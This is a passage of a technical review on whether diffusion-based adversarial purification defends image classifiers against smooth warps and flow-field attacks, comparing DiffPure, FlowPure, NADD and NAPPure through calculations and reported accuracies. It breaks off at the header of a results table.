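Suppose some measurement of natural images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and an attack shifts the mean by 0.1. The divergence starts at 0.5. By t = 0.1, the noising process has shrunk the shift slightly and greatly widened both curves, so the divergence has fallen to 0.04. Someone who saw only the noised values could barely tell clean images from attacked ones.

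The proof assumes nothing about q apart from technical conditions on the smoothness of the distributions, so it covers additive perturbations, smoothed flow fields and true diffeomorphisms. This generality is the defenders' best argument, because no comparable theorem supports adversarial training against unforeseen attacks.

However, the theorem concerns whole collections of images and does not determine what happens to any single image. Suppose an attacker replaced every cat in CIFAR-10 with a randomly chosen dog, and every dog with a randomly chosen cat. CIFAR-10 contains as many cats as dogs, so the distribution would stay the same and the divergence would be zero even before purification. Purification would then return natural images of dogs for all the original cats. A real attacker can't do this without people noticing, but the example shows that matching distributions do not imply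 matching labels. Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class.

The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly noise hides an attack. Every attack becomes harder to distinguish from clean data as noise increases, but some may need so much noise that the object in the picture disappears first.

A second theorem does concern single images. Under the assumption that the length of s never exceeds ½C_s, the purified image x̂ and the clean image x satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

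‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x_a − x‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s, where γ = ½∫₀^{t*} β(s) ds.

C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen δ. The second and third terms grow with t*, so the theorem limits how much purification can damage the content. It doesn't show that purification removes anything, because the bound is tightest at t* = 0, where the purifier returns the attacked image. The bound is also loose: for a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 27, while the longest additive perturbation within the 8/255 limit has length 3.5 on the same scale.

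### Removing the attack without losing the content

The choice of t* decides how much of the input survives. Nie and colleagues solve a one-dimensional case exactly, to check their gradient calculations, and it also shows how the trade-off arises. Let the data be a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v. If an attacker changes that number, the share of the change that remains after purification, averaged over the random noise, is

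α v / (α v + 1 − α).

The table shows this for a feature that varies little among natural images (v = 0.01) and one that varies a lot (v = 1), using the β settings above.

| t* | Noise, in levels out of 255 | Share kept if v = 0.01 | Share kept if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 25% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 66 | 4% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 0.7% | 40% |

Natural images rarely contain faint speckle, so it belongs in the column for v = 0.01. At t* = 0.1, purification removes 92% of the speckle and leaves the picture's broad features mostly intact. It also removes real fine detail, which the diffusion model replaces with plausible new detail. Adding more noise removes more of the attack, but by t* = 0.3 it also removes most of the broad features. Real images do not follow bell curves, so the percentages are only illustrative.

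A purifier that reproduces its input too faithfully fails in the opposite way. Nie and colleagues also purified photographs of faces with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it from that code. With this purifier, a classifier that detects eyeglasses kept 99.4% accuracy on clean images but had 0% under additive perturbations of up to 16/255. With DiffPure at t* = 0.5, the classifier had 93.8% clean accuracy and 90.6% robust accuracy against the same attack.

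On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under one adaptive additive attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. *FlowPure* reports that the same type of classifier has a clean accuracy of 95.8% without a purifier. It also ran each clean image through DiffPure ten times to measure the effect of the random noise. The classifier was right 90.0% of the time on average, but it was right all ten times for only 73.7% of images. Roughly one image in four was therefore misclassified at least once without any attack.

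The best noise level also depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy under each attack rises with t* and then falls, peaking at 0.075 to 0.1 for the additive attacks and at 0.15 for stAdv. They infer from this that stAdv changes the images the most. Choosing t* well therefore requires some idea of how strong the attack will be, even if training requires no knowledge of the attack.

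### The test on unseen attacks

The defenders' direct evidence on deformations comes from one experiment. Nie and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, fixed t* at 0.125 for all attacks, and measured accuracy under stAdv and two additive attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. One additive attack was limited to 8/255 in the L∞ norm and the other to 1 in the L2 norm. The table compares the results with adversarially trained networks. PAT and the two versions of Adversarial Coreset Training, labelled CRAIG and GradMatch, are forms of adversarial training designed to protect against attacks not used in training.

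| Defence | Clean | L∞ | L2 | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained on stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| CRAIG | 83.2% | 40.0% | 33.9% | 49.6% |
| GradMatch | 83.1% | 39.2% | 34.1% | 48.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure has the highest figure in every column. Under stAdv, it leads the network trained on that attack by 1.1 points, but this is too small to count, since Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. Even a tie is impressive, because DiffPure was not trained on warped images.

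DiffPure is also least accurate under stAdv. Its accuracy falls from the clean figure by about 18 points under the additive attacks and by 33 points under stAdv. Later evaluations with stronger attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy under additive attacks, and its accuracy under stAdv depends on the strength of the attack in the same way.

Nie and colleagues ran stAdv with PAT's released code and default settings, but don't state the number of gradient steps. stAdv's flow fields need not be invertible, so the result does not directly concern diffeomorphic attacks. The original stAdv doesn't limit the size of the warp, but this version limits it to 0.05, in a unit that Nie and colleagues don't state. In the coordinates common in image-warping software, which run from −1 to 1 across the picture, 0.05 would be 0.8 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, so neighbouring pixels could still swap places by moving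 towards each other.

The attack was adaptive. Nie and colleagues computed its gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to retrace the denoising process instead of storing every step. They averaged each gradient over 20 runs because accuracy under stAdv kept falling until that point, whereas 5 runs were enough for the L∞ attack. The baseline figures come from the papers that introduced those defences. Those networks are not random, so an attacker can compute their gradients exactly, and their figures are probably closer to the true worst case than DiffPure's.

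The 55.0% could mean that DiffPure removes many warps, or that its randomness makes damaging warps hard to find. Randomness matters against additive attacks. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under the L∞ attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compute an attack on the classifier alone and then purify the result, since randomness cannot mislead an attacker who ignores the purifier. Nie and colleagues did this for additive attacks on a WideResNet. Accuracy after purification was 89.6% under the L∞ attack and 90.4% under the L2 attack, both within a point of the clean accuracy, so DiffPure had undone almost all the damage. They report no such test for stAdv, so their results don't show whether DiffPure removes warps.

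They concede one exception to the general claim. Diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against changes to an image's colours. Such changes can also leave an image looking natural.

### Later purifiers

Later work tries to remove more of the attack without losing more of the image's content. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trains a variational autoencoder together with a classifier that takes the autoencoder's compressed code as input. The purifier searches for a small correction to each incoming image that lowers the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt version. Attacked images should have unusually large errors because the autoencoder learned to rebuild only natural images.

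Unlike DiffPure's convergence theorem, this approach gives a guarantee for single images. Let τ be the largest change that doesn't alter how a person reads the image, and κ the reconstruction error on the clean image. The method then withstands any additive perturbation of size up to (τ − κ)/2. If τ is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, the attack and the correction may each move the image by up to 0.1, and reconstruction may add another 0.1. The rebuilt image is then at most 0.3 from the original, so a person would still label it correctly.

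The guarantee assumes that the classifier always agrees with what a person would see in the rebuilt image. Yang and colleagues use joint training to encourage this agreement, but they can't guarantee it. Their theory also measures attacks by pixel norms, which are a poor measure of warps. They cite 85/255, or 0.33, as a change per pixel that people tolerate on MNIST digits. With that value for τ, the guarantee covers changes of at most 0.17 even if reconstruction is perfect, but shifting a sharp edge by half a pixel changes pixels by 0.5. The proof would work with other measures of distance, but someone would have to find one that assigns small distances to small warps.

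*FlowPure* replaces the diffusion model with a network trained by flow matching. One version trains the network on pairs of an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁. The network takes points x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ on the straight line between them and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. At test time, the purifier starts from the input and follows the predicted velocities, without adding noise.

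This version largely avoids the trade-off if the attacker doesn't know about the purifier. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on projected gradient descent had a clean accuracy of 96.0%, slightly higher than the undefended classifier's, and was 92.2% accurate under that attack. But this version depends on the attack it was trained on, and the general case for purification rests on not depending on any particular attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a network trained on Carlini–Wagner, another additive attack, was 75.5% accurate under that attack and 28.7% accurate under projected gradient descent. Against an adaptive attacker, the accuracy of both versions fell to about 1% on CIFAR-10.

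A second version learns only from clean images and Gaussian noise, as DiffPure does, and adds noise at test time. It was 43.1% accurate under the strongest adaptive attack in the study, compared with 40.6% for DiffPure, and the two were about equally accurate on clean images. All the attacks in the main experiments are additive. Engineers could train the first version on pairs of warped and original images, but they would need to know the warps in advance.

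Nguyen and colleagues' method, NADD, keeps the diffusion model but uses far more noise. For CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with 0.34 on the same scale for DiffPure at t* = 0.1. That much noise would normally destroy the image's content, so each denoising step also pulls the image towards a target near the submitted one. The target lies in a random direction from the submitted image, at a distance between 0.75 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues call this region a ring. Its outer edge keeps the content close to the submitted image, and its inner edge stops the purifier from copying that image exactly, including the attack.

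The pull ends when the noise falls to 0.585, and ordinary denoising removes what remains. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the pull to the end, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attack. On ImageNet, under additive perturbations of up to 4/255, the full method reached 44.2% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier purifier, and took about 1 second per image instead of 47. On CIFAR-10, it was 71.1% accurate under AutoAttack but 59.5% under a long run of projected gradient descent. The best adversarially trained network of the same design was 66.0% accurate under that longer attack.

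Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD only on additive perturbations. Its success against them depends on the final denoising steps, which remove fine patterns after the pull has restored the broad layout of the submitted image. If an attacker had warped that image, the pull would restore the warped layout.

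## The case that smooth deformations survive purification

Unlike NADD, DiffPure does not pull its output towards the submitted image, but it may still reproduce a warped layout because strong edges remain visible through its noise. The argument against purification is that a denoiser removes changes that make an image look unnatural, whereas a slight smooth warp leaves it looking natural. Testing this argument requires knowing how much a warp changes the pixels and how a denoiser weighs such changes against what it has learned about natural images.

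### The size of a small warp in pixel values

For a small displacement, the warped image is approximately

y(u) = x(u + τ(u)) ≈ x(u) + ∇x(u) · τ(u),

where ∇x(u), the image gradient, is the rate at which the colour changes as one moves across the picture. The change in a pixel is therefore the image gradient times the displacement. At an edge where the brightness rises by 0.6 from one pixel to the next, a displacement of half a pixel changes the pixel by 0.3, nearly ten times the additive limit of 8/255, or 0.031.

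Suppose such an edge runs for 20 pixels through a CIFAR-10 image, with the same contrast in red, green and blue. Moving it by half a pixel changes 60 of the image's 3,072 values, and the change has an L2 length of 2.3. An additive attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of only 1.7. The warp makes a few large changes along an existing edge, while the additive attack makes many small changes, including in areas where a natural image would be smooth.

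Large changes can be harder for a denoiser to undo than small ones, because they are harder to hide under noise.

### Why a denoiser keeps the warp

DiffPure's denoiser receives a noisy image x_t and has to produce a clean image x₀ that could have led to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate is

p(x₀ | x_t) ∝ p(x₀) · exp( −‖x_t − √α x₀‖² / (2(1 − α)) ).

The first factor, the prior, is the probability of x₀ as a natural image. The second, the data term, measures how well x₀ fits the noisy image. With a perfect score network, the reverse process would sample a clean image from this distribution. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) likewise describes the reverse process as approximate Bayesian inference.

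Now compare two candidates, the original image x and the altered image x_a that the attacker submitted. Since the noise went on top of x_a, the data term is usually larger for x_a. The logarithm of the ratio between the two data terms is, on average,

‖x_a − x‖² / (2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise after the image returns to full contrast. The purifier will undo the change only if log p(x) exceeds log p(x_a) by more than this amount. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

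Alotaibi and Ahmed call DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, so its noise schedule is a reasonable test case. At t* = 0.1, σ is about 0.17 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The following figures for the two changes are calculated from DiffPure's formula and the usual β settings, not taken from measurements in any paper.

| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | Squared length | Advantage of the altered image in the data term |
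|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 3,072 × 0.0314² = 3.02 | 52 nats |
| A 20-pixel edge of contrast 0.6 moved by half a pixel | 60 × 0.3² = 5.4 | 93 nats |

The exact advantage depends on the random noise and typically varies by about 10 nats in the first case and 14 in the second.

For noise, the prior easily outweighs the 52 nats. In the earlier one-dimensional model, natural images had a variance of 0.01 along the directions of faint speckle, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a standard deviation of 0.05 on the scale used here. The prior therefore penalises the full 8/255 noise by 3.02/(2 × 0.05²), or about 605 nats. The share of the change that survives is 52/(52 + 605), or 8%, which agrees with the earlier table.

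For the warp, the prior would have to favor the original image by 93 nats, making it about 10^40 times as probable as the warped one. This seems unlikely, because a photographer who stood slightly to one side would have recorded the edge half a pixel away, and natural photographs contain edges in every position. A diffusion model may have learned that wheels are round and lamp posts are straight, which would make some warps less probable. But a half-pixel shift in a 32-pixel picture changes these shapes only slightly, and many objects, such as cats and frogs, have no exact shape.

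Yuezhang and Wei suggest that clean images don't sit at the peaks of the distribution that a diffusion model learns, since a model with a peak at every training image might not generalise to new ones. If so, the denoiser doesn't pull a deformed image back to the particular photograph that the attacker started from.

By the same calculation, the noisy image determines the edge's position with a standard deviation of 0.04 pixels, assuming the whole edge moves together and every position is equally likely beforehand. The purifier may generate new texture on either side, but it should place the edge within about a tenth of a pixel of where the attacker left it.

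### Smoothness and invertibility

The calculation changes if the attacker moves each row of the edge separately. A single row contains only three changed values, so the noise leaves the edge's position in that row uncertain by 0.16 pixels. If the attacker shifts alternate rows half a pixel left and right, the data term still gives the altered image 93 nats, but the edge becomes a sawtooth, which is rare in photographs. If natural edges typically depart from a smooth line by 0.05 pixels from row to row, the prior penalises the sawtooth by 1,000 nats. The purifier would then straighten the edge and keep only about 9% of the displacement.

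Survival therefore depends mainly on how smooth the warp is, and less on whether it is invertible. DiffPure would remove most of the sawtooth even if it were part of a diffeomorphism with very fine wiggles. A broad, gentle flow field should survive even if it folds in a small patch of sky. Velocity fields with a low cut-off frequency produce warps that are both smooth and invertible, so the argument is strongest for smooth diffeomorphic attacks. It is weaker for jagged flow fields, which stAdv permits because it only lightly penalises differences between neighbours. Broad additive changes should also survive better than speckle, which is one motive for low-frequency attacks.

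However, smoother warps can be less effective. ADef, for example, succeeded less often with wider smoothing filters, even against an undefended classifier. An attacker facing DiffPure therefore needs a warp that is smooth enough to survive purification and still changes the classifier's prediction.

The calculation simplifies in several ways. A real score network is imperfect and takes a finite number of steps. Real edges are blurred and differ in contrast between colours, and a real warp moves many of them at once, which increases the advantage of the altered image. The calculation also compares only two images, while a denoiser can produce an enormous number. For speckle, it rarely returns the original and usually produces a third image with different fine detail. The figures show which changes a good denoiser can be expected to keep, but they don't measure what DiffPure does.

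### How purifiers shrink small changes

Yuezhang and Wei measured how diffusion purifiers affect additive changes to images, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images at the noise levels Nie and colleagues had chosen for each dataset. They did not test flow fields or diffeomorphisms, so their results are relevant to warps only through the mechanism they reveal.

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, contrary to the common explanation that denoising carries them back. Projected gradient descent moved the images by an average L2 distance of 1.08. Adding noise increased the distance from the originals to 8.98, close to the 8.9 that the schedule used above predicts from noise alone. Denoising reduced it only to 3.65, more than three times the distance before purification. Images perturbed with random noise of about the same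 size as the attack were 3.60 from the originals after purification, which suggests that the purifier's own changes account for most of the distance.

The purified images were also less similar to the originals on SSIM, which compares local structure instead of individual pixels. But FID, a measure of the distance between two collections of images, fell. This fits DiffPure's convergence theorem, which is about distributions, not single images.

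To find out where the added distance came from, Yuezhang and Wei tested the purifier's randomness separately from its response to the input. They first purified the same image many times with fresh noise, and the outputs lay an average of 3.28 from their centre. They then fixed the random numbers and purified many slightly different versions of one image. The inputs lay 1.00 from their centre, and the outputs 0.24 from theirs. So the purifier shrinks differences between inputs when its randomness is fixed, but fresh noise scatters the outputs much more widely.

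They call the shrinkage the compression rate. For a change η to an image x, it is

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where f is the purifier with its random numbers fixed. A CR of 1 means that the change passes through at full size, and a CR of 0 means that it disappears. They averaged CR over random noise with the same limit as the attack, which requires no gradients, and compared it with robust accuracy under projected gradient descent. The attacker in these tests knew the random numbers that the purifier would use.

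| Noising steps | Average CR | Robust accuracy with fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 (t* = 0.1) | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

Other versions of the purifier, including one that skips the noising stage and one with a deterministic reverse process, fell on nearly the same curve. Yuezhang and Wei attribute the curve to the classifier's own weaknesses. A purifier with a CR of 0.23 reduces an attack of 8/255 to roughly 1.8/255, which some images can withstand. Yuezhang and Wei measured the largest perturbation the classifier could tolerate on each image and used this to predict robust accuracy from CR alone. They predicted 26.0% for the standard purifier and measured 23.7%. For the deterministic version, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%.

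If the theory extends to warps, the edge calculation implies that at t* = 0.1 a smooth half-pixel displacement keeps more than 99% of its size, provided that natural edges vary in position by at least half a pixel. Compression would then give almost no protection against the displacement, and any robustness would have to come from the purifier's randomness or the new detail it adds.

### On-manifold and off-manifold changes

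Yuezhang and Wei explain why some changes shrink more than others by first treating natural images as a multivariate bell curve. Suppose that an image repeatedly takes small steps of size h towards higher probability. Along a direction in which natural images have variance s², one step multiplies a change by

1 − h/s².

If the variance s² in a direction is 1 and the step size h is 0.001, each step keeps 99.9% of the change, and 100 steps keep about 90%. If s² is 0.01, each step keeps 90%, and 100 steps keep less than 0.01%. High-variance directions run along the data manifold, and low-variance ones lead off it. In the simulation, only 40 of the 3,072 directions were on the manifold, so a random change is almost entirely off-manifold and nearly all of it disappears.

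A diffusion model's distribution is not Gaussian, so they use the score network to define the directions. At each point, a direction is on-manifold if the score changes little along it and off-manifold if the score changes quickly. They derive that a denoising step shrinks the off-manifold part of a perturbation and leaves the on-manifold part at about its original size. The noising stage contributes little, reducing any perturbation by at most about 10%.

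They tested this by adding a random change and tracking it through the denoising steps. The change first shrank at the rate predicted for off-manifold changes. The shrinkage then slowed toward the on-manifold rate, as expected if most of the off-manifold part was gone and what remained lay along the manifold.

This supports the general mechanism, but part of the conclusion follows from the definition. If "on-manifold" means that the score changes little in that direction, then a denoiser driven by the score must preserve on-manifold changes. The experiment shows that random noise starts out mostly off the manifold in this sense, but not that a warp lies on it. Establishing that would require computing CR for warps, which can be done with the existing method by purifying an image and its warped copy with the same random numbers and comparing the outputs.

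### The part played by randomness

The same experiments show how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from compression. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 71.9% when the purifier drew fresh random numbers for the test, but 23.7% when the attacker used the same random numbers as the purifier. On ImageNet, robust accuracy under a similar attack with approximate gradients was 63.7% with fresh randomness and 29.5% without it. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

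An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers used in purification attacks the wrong function. Attacks that Yuezhang and Wei computed with two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging the gradient over 15 runs raised the correlation with the best attack to 0.17 and lowered accuracy to 59.3%.

They connect this to the shape of the region that fools the classifier. In their model, a small perturbation succeeds if its component in one particular direction is large enough, regardless of its other components. To test this, they gradually turned random perturbations towards a successful attack while keeping their length fixed. For most images, accuracy dropped sharply once the perturbation pointed closely enough in the right direction. An attack computed for one set of random numbers rarely points closely enough in the direction needed for another set.

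The 23.7% figure is an estimate of the accuracy that compression alone achieves against additive attacks, which compression should handle best. It is not the accuracy to expect in use, because a real attacker usually can't know the random numbers in advance. Compression should help less against smooth warps, but how much randomness would help against them is unclear. Nie and colleagues needed more runs to get stable gradients for stAdv than for additive attacks, so randomness can hinder flow-field attacks too.

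### Purifiers rarely restore the original

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how eight purifiers respond to noise in ImageNet-style photographs, pixel by pixel. The purifiers ranged from simple blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure and several later diffusion purifiers. For each photograph, the researchers averaged ten purified copies to get a baseline. They then randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by exactly 16/255, purified the noisy photograph ten times and averaged again. After repeating this with five noise patterns, they sorted the pixel values into three groups.

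- If the output stayed within 2/255 of the baseline for all five patterns, they classed the value as purified.
- If the output always moved in the same direction, although the noise had gone both up and down, they classed it as smooth.
- They classed all other values as sensitive, because the output still depended on the noise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely recovers the original input and more often redirects the perturbation into a consistent change. They also found that diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean photographs, while blurring and JPEG compression leave the photographs closer to the original.

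Some of the smooth values may come from noise in the baseline. All five comparisons share one baseline, so if it is too high by chance, all five differences will tend to be negative. With six equally noisy averages, the baseline is the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time. Requiring every difference to exceed 2/255 reduces this share, but perhaps not by much, since the scatter Yuezhang and Wei measured on CIFAR-10 is about 15 levels per pixel value, or roughly 5 after averaging ten runs. This problem doesn't affect deterministic purifiers such as JPEG. The finding that diffusion purifiers don't restore the original also agrees with the distances Yuezhang and Wei measured.

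Wang and colleagues also showed that additive perturbations can survive purification if the attacker selects them for it. With a limit of 4/255, an attack computed on the classifier alone fooled it on 6.0% of images after DiffPure. An attack computed through a simplified diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps succeeded on 63.6%, although they hadn't used DiffPure to design it. They made their maps with random noise and their attacks with additive perturbations, so neither shows how a purifier responds to smoothed flow fields or diffeomorphisms. Both results still weaken the assumption that purification would return a warped image to its original shape, since it doesn't reliably undo even the changes it was designed to remove.

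### The defenders' reply: add more noise

Defenders can answer that noise also obscures geometric changes, so a purifier that fails at one noise level may succeed at a higher one. The calculation partly supports this argument. The table extends the calculation to other noise levels, with the same edge and half-pixel displacement.

| t* | Noise (σ, pixel values from 0 to 1) | Advantage of the moved edge | Uncertainty about the edge's position |
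|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 356 nats | 0.02 pixels |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 93 nats | 0.04 pixels |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 40 nats | 0.06 pixels |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 7 nats | 0.13 pixels |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.9 nats | 0.37 pixels |

At t* = 0.3, the prior has to make up only 7 nats, so even a prior that mildly favors straight lines or round wheels could undo part of the warp. By t* = 0.5, the noise nearly hides the displacement. Where the prior doesn't favor any position for the edge, the purifier still won't move the edge back, but it will place it at random within a range that widens as t* grows. That could also help, because classifiers are much more robust to random deformations than to adversarially chosen ones.

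Nie and colleagues' best noise level against stAdv, whose flow fields may fold, was higher than their best against additive attacks. This gives the reply some support. But accuracy under stAdv fell again beyond a t* of 0.15, where the calculation still gives the moved edge an advantage of up to 40 nats. On CIFAR-10, the noise apparently destroys the evidence for the correct label before it hides the position of a strong edge.

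Extra noise also lowers clean accuracy and makes purification slower. Yuezhang and Wei compared attacked images with their originals using CLIP, a network whose internal representation reflects an image's content. Purification brought the images closer to the originals in this representation with up to 50 noising steps, but moved them further away with 100 steps and further still with 150. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adds that accuracy on standard test images can hide the damage, because a diffusion purifier is more likely to cause errors on images that differ slightly from its training data, even if the classifier alone would label them correctly.

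Objects in larger images remain recognisable under more noise, and Nie and colleagues used a t* of 0.5 for photographs of faces. But higher resolution also makes edges longer, which helps preserve an object's outline, including any warp. In an image eight times as wide, the same edge would be 160 pixels long, and moving it by half a pixel would give the altered image an advantage of about 7 nats even at t* = 0.5. If the attacker moved it by four pixels, the same fraction of the image's width as before, the advantage would be about 120 nats.

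### The missing direct test

Two searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no paper that tests a guaranteed diffeomorphic attack against a diffusion purifier, though one may exist elsewhere. The experiment would be simple to set up. An attacker would choose a smooth velocity field that fools the classifier, compute the warp by scaling and squaring, check its Jacobian determinant for folds, and pass the warped image through DiffPure. Image-alignment software like that used in medical imaging could then estimate how much of the displacement remained. The calculation predicts that nearly all of a smooth half-pixel warp would remain at t* = 0.1. If DiffPure removed half of it, the argument would be wrong in some important respect.

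Such a test would also have to record the label the classifier assigns, because a warp can survive purification while its effect on the classifier disappears. A displacement of half a pixel may fool a classifier partly through the exact pixel values it produces along edges and in fine texture. DiffPure replaces much of that detail, so the purified image could keep the warped outline and still receive the correct label. The random detail DiffPure adds could also push an image near the boundary between two labels to the wrong side.

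This possibility makes it hard to draw conclusions about geometry from published accuracies, including the 55.0% that Nie and colleagues measured under stAdv. Nan and colleagues report a much lower accuracy for DiffPure, 22% to 23%, under their own smoothed flow fields, which may also fold. The lower figure is closer to what one would expect if most warps survive purification, but the two teams used different attacks with different displacement limits.

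## The case for purifiers that estimate the deformation

A denoiser keeps a smooth warp because the warped picture fits the submitted pixels much better than the original does. Nan and colleagues propose a purifier, NAPPure, that searches simultaneously for a clean image and a flow field that would warp it into the submitted one. The original can then also fit the submitted pixels, once the flow field is applied to it.

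Proponents of purifiers that estimate the deformation hold that ordinary purifiers fail on warps because they treat every attack as an additive perturbation. Any warp can be written as an additive change, the difference between the warped and original images, but that difference is large. A purifier that can change pixels that much can produce natural images of several classes, so it might turn a warped 3 on a speed-limit sign into an 8 instead of straightening it.

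### The three-term objective

Let x_a be the submitted image, x a candidate for the clean image and τ a candidate flow field. By Bayes' rule,

p(x, τ | x_a) ∝ p(x) · p(τ) · p(x_a | x, τ).

NAPPure looks for the pair with the highest probability. It approximates the logarithm of each factor and minimises

L(x, τ) = E‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖² + λ₁‖τ‖² + λ₂‖x_a − x(id + τ)‖².

The first term represents the likelihood of the image x. It adds noise n of strength σ to x, denoises the result with the diffusion model D, and measures how far the output lies from x. A typical natural image comes back nearly unchanged, so the term is small. The second term, the prior on the perturbation, sums the squared displacements. It is smallest when nothing moves, which favours leaving clean images unchanged. The third term, reconstruction, warps the candidate image and compares it with the image the attacker submitted.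 Requiring an exact match made the optimisation difficult, so Nan and colleagues allow small mismatches, treating them as faint noise added after the warp.

The same objective covers other attacks. For a blur, the third term applies a blurring filter instead of a flow field to x. An engineer has to supply a formula for the change, a penalty on its parameters, and the parameter values that leave an image unchanged.

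### The alternating updates

The search starts with x equal to the submitted image and τ equal to zero. To defend against warps on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (small photographs of 43 types of traffic sign), it runs 500 rounds. Each round draws fresh noise with a strength between 0.4 and 0.6, changes x to lower the first and third terms, and changes τ to lower the second and third. The purifier then discards τ and passes the final x to the classifier.

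Suppose an attacker has warped an image of a round sign so that its rim looks dented. At the start, x is the submitted image and the flow field τ is zero, so the reconstruction term is zero. The likelihood term first begins to fill in the dent in x, because the denoiser has learned from round signs. This creates a mismatch with the submitted image, and τ adjusts so that warping x reproduces the dent. After that, x can become rounder with little increase in the reconstruction term. If τ had to stay at zero, the reconstruction term would keep pulling the dent back into x.

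The purifier must estimate 5,120 unknowns from the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 image, 3,072 for the clean image and 2,048 for the flow. Many pairs of clean image and flow therefore reproduce the submitted image perfectly, and the choice among them depends on the first two terms.

### The additive case

Nan and colleagues also show what happens if the change is an additive perturbation r. The reconstruction term becomes λ₂‖x_a − x − r‖². Assume that every r is equally likely beforehand. Whatever x is, the choice r = x_a − x makes the term zero (the paper prints the opposite sign, a slip that does not affect the argument). The second and third terms then drop out, and only

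max log p(x) over all x

is left. This is the objective of likelihood maximisation, or LM, a purifier from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). They conclude that earlier purifiers are inherently designed for additive perturbations.

The algebra is right, but LM's objective doesn't exclude warps, because an unrestricted additive perturbation can turn any image into any other. The objective doesn't favor undoing a warp over redrawing the image in some other way.

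*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* also restricts LM in a way that the derivation leaves out, running it for only five steps and letting no pixel value change by more than 8/255. Moving a strong edge back by half a pixel takes far larger changes, so LM could not undo a small warp even if it were given the original image.

NAPPure's additive version doesn't reduce exactly to LM either, because it penalises ‖r‖² instead of weighting every r equally. Solving for the best r leaves a penalty on the purified image's distance from the submitted image, with weight λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is about 0.1 at the published settings.

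### Which warps the purifier can recover

The purifier has no access to the original, so it can only undo a warp that made the image less probable. If the warped image is as probable as the original, the best solution is to keep the submitted image and estimate no warp, because this gives an equally high likelihood, no displacement penalty and a perfect reconstruction.

A one-dimensional model makes the balance visible. Suppose that the edges of some kind of object vary around their expected position with variance v, and that the purifier expects warps with variance u. If an edge turns up away from its expected position, the most probable explanation assigns the share

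v / (v + u)

of the distance to the object and the rest to a warp. The object's share stays in the purified image.

As an invented example, suppose the rim of a traffic sign typically departs from a perfect circle by 0.1 pixels, and warps typically move edges by 0.5 pixels. Then v is 0.01, u is 0.25, and the purifier keeps 4% of the displacement. If the outline of a cat varies by 2 pixels, the purifier keeps 94%. DiffPure has no term for a warp, so its only uncertainty about an edge's position comes from the noise it adds. At t* = 0.1 that noise blurs the position of a 20-pixel edge by only 0.04 pixels, so by the same formula DiffPure would keep nearly 90% of the displacement even on the sign. The third view should therefore be strongest on objects whose shape varies little under the diffusion model's prior.

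### Results on flow-field attacks

Nan and colleagues tested 512 images each from GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attack limits each component of the displacement to 1.2 on GTSRB and ImageNet and to 3 on CIFAR-10, then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 1.5. It uses APGD-CE, a form of projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, and they describe it as white-box for every defence. They used the same kind of diffusion model for all the purifiers on a dataset, so DiffPure here is a rebuilt version. In the table, "flow" is robust accuracy under this attack. The joint version of NAPPure runs without information about the type of attack.

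| Defence | GTSRB clean | GTSRB flow | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 flow | ImageNet clean | ImageNet flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
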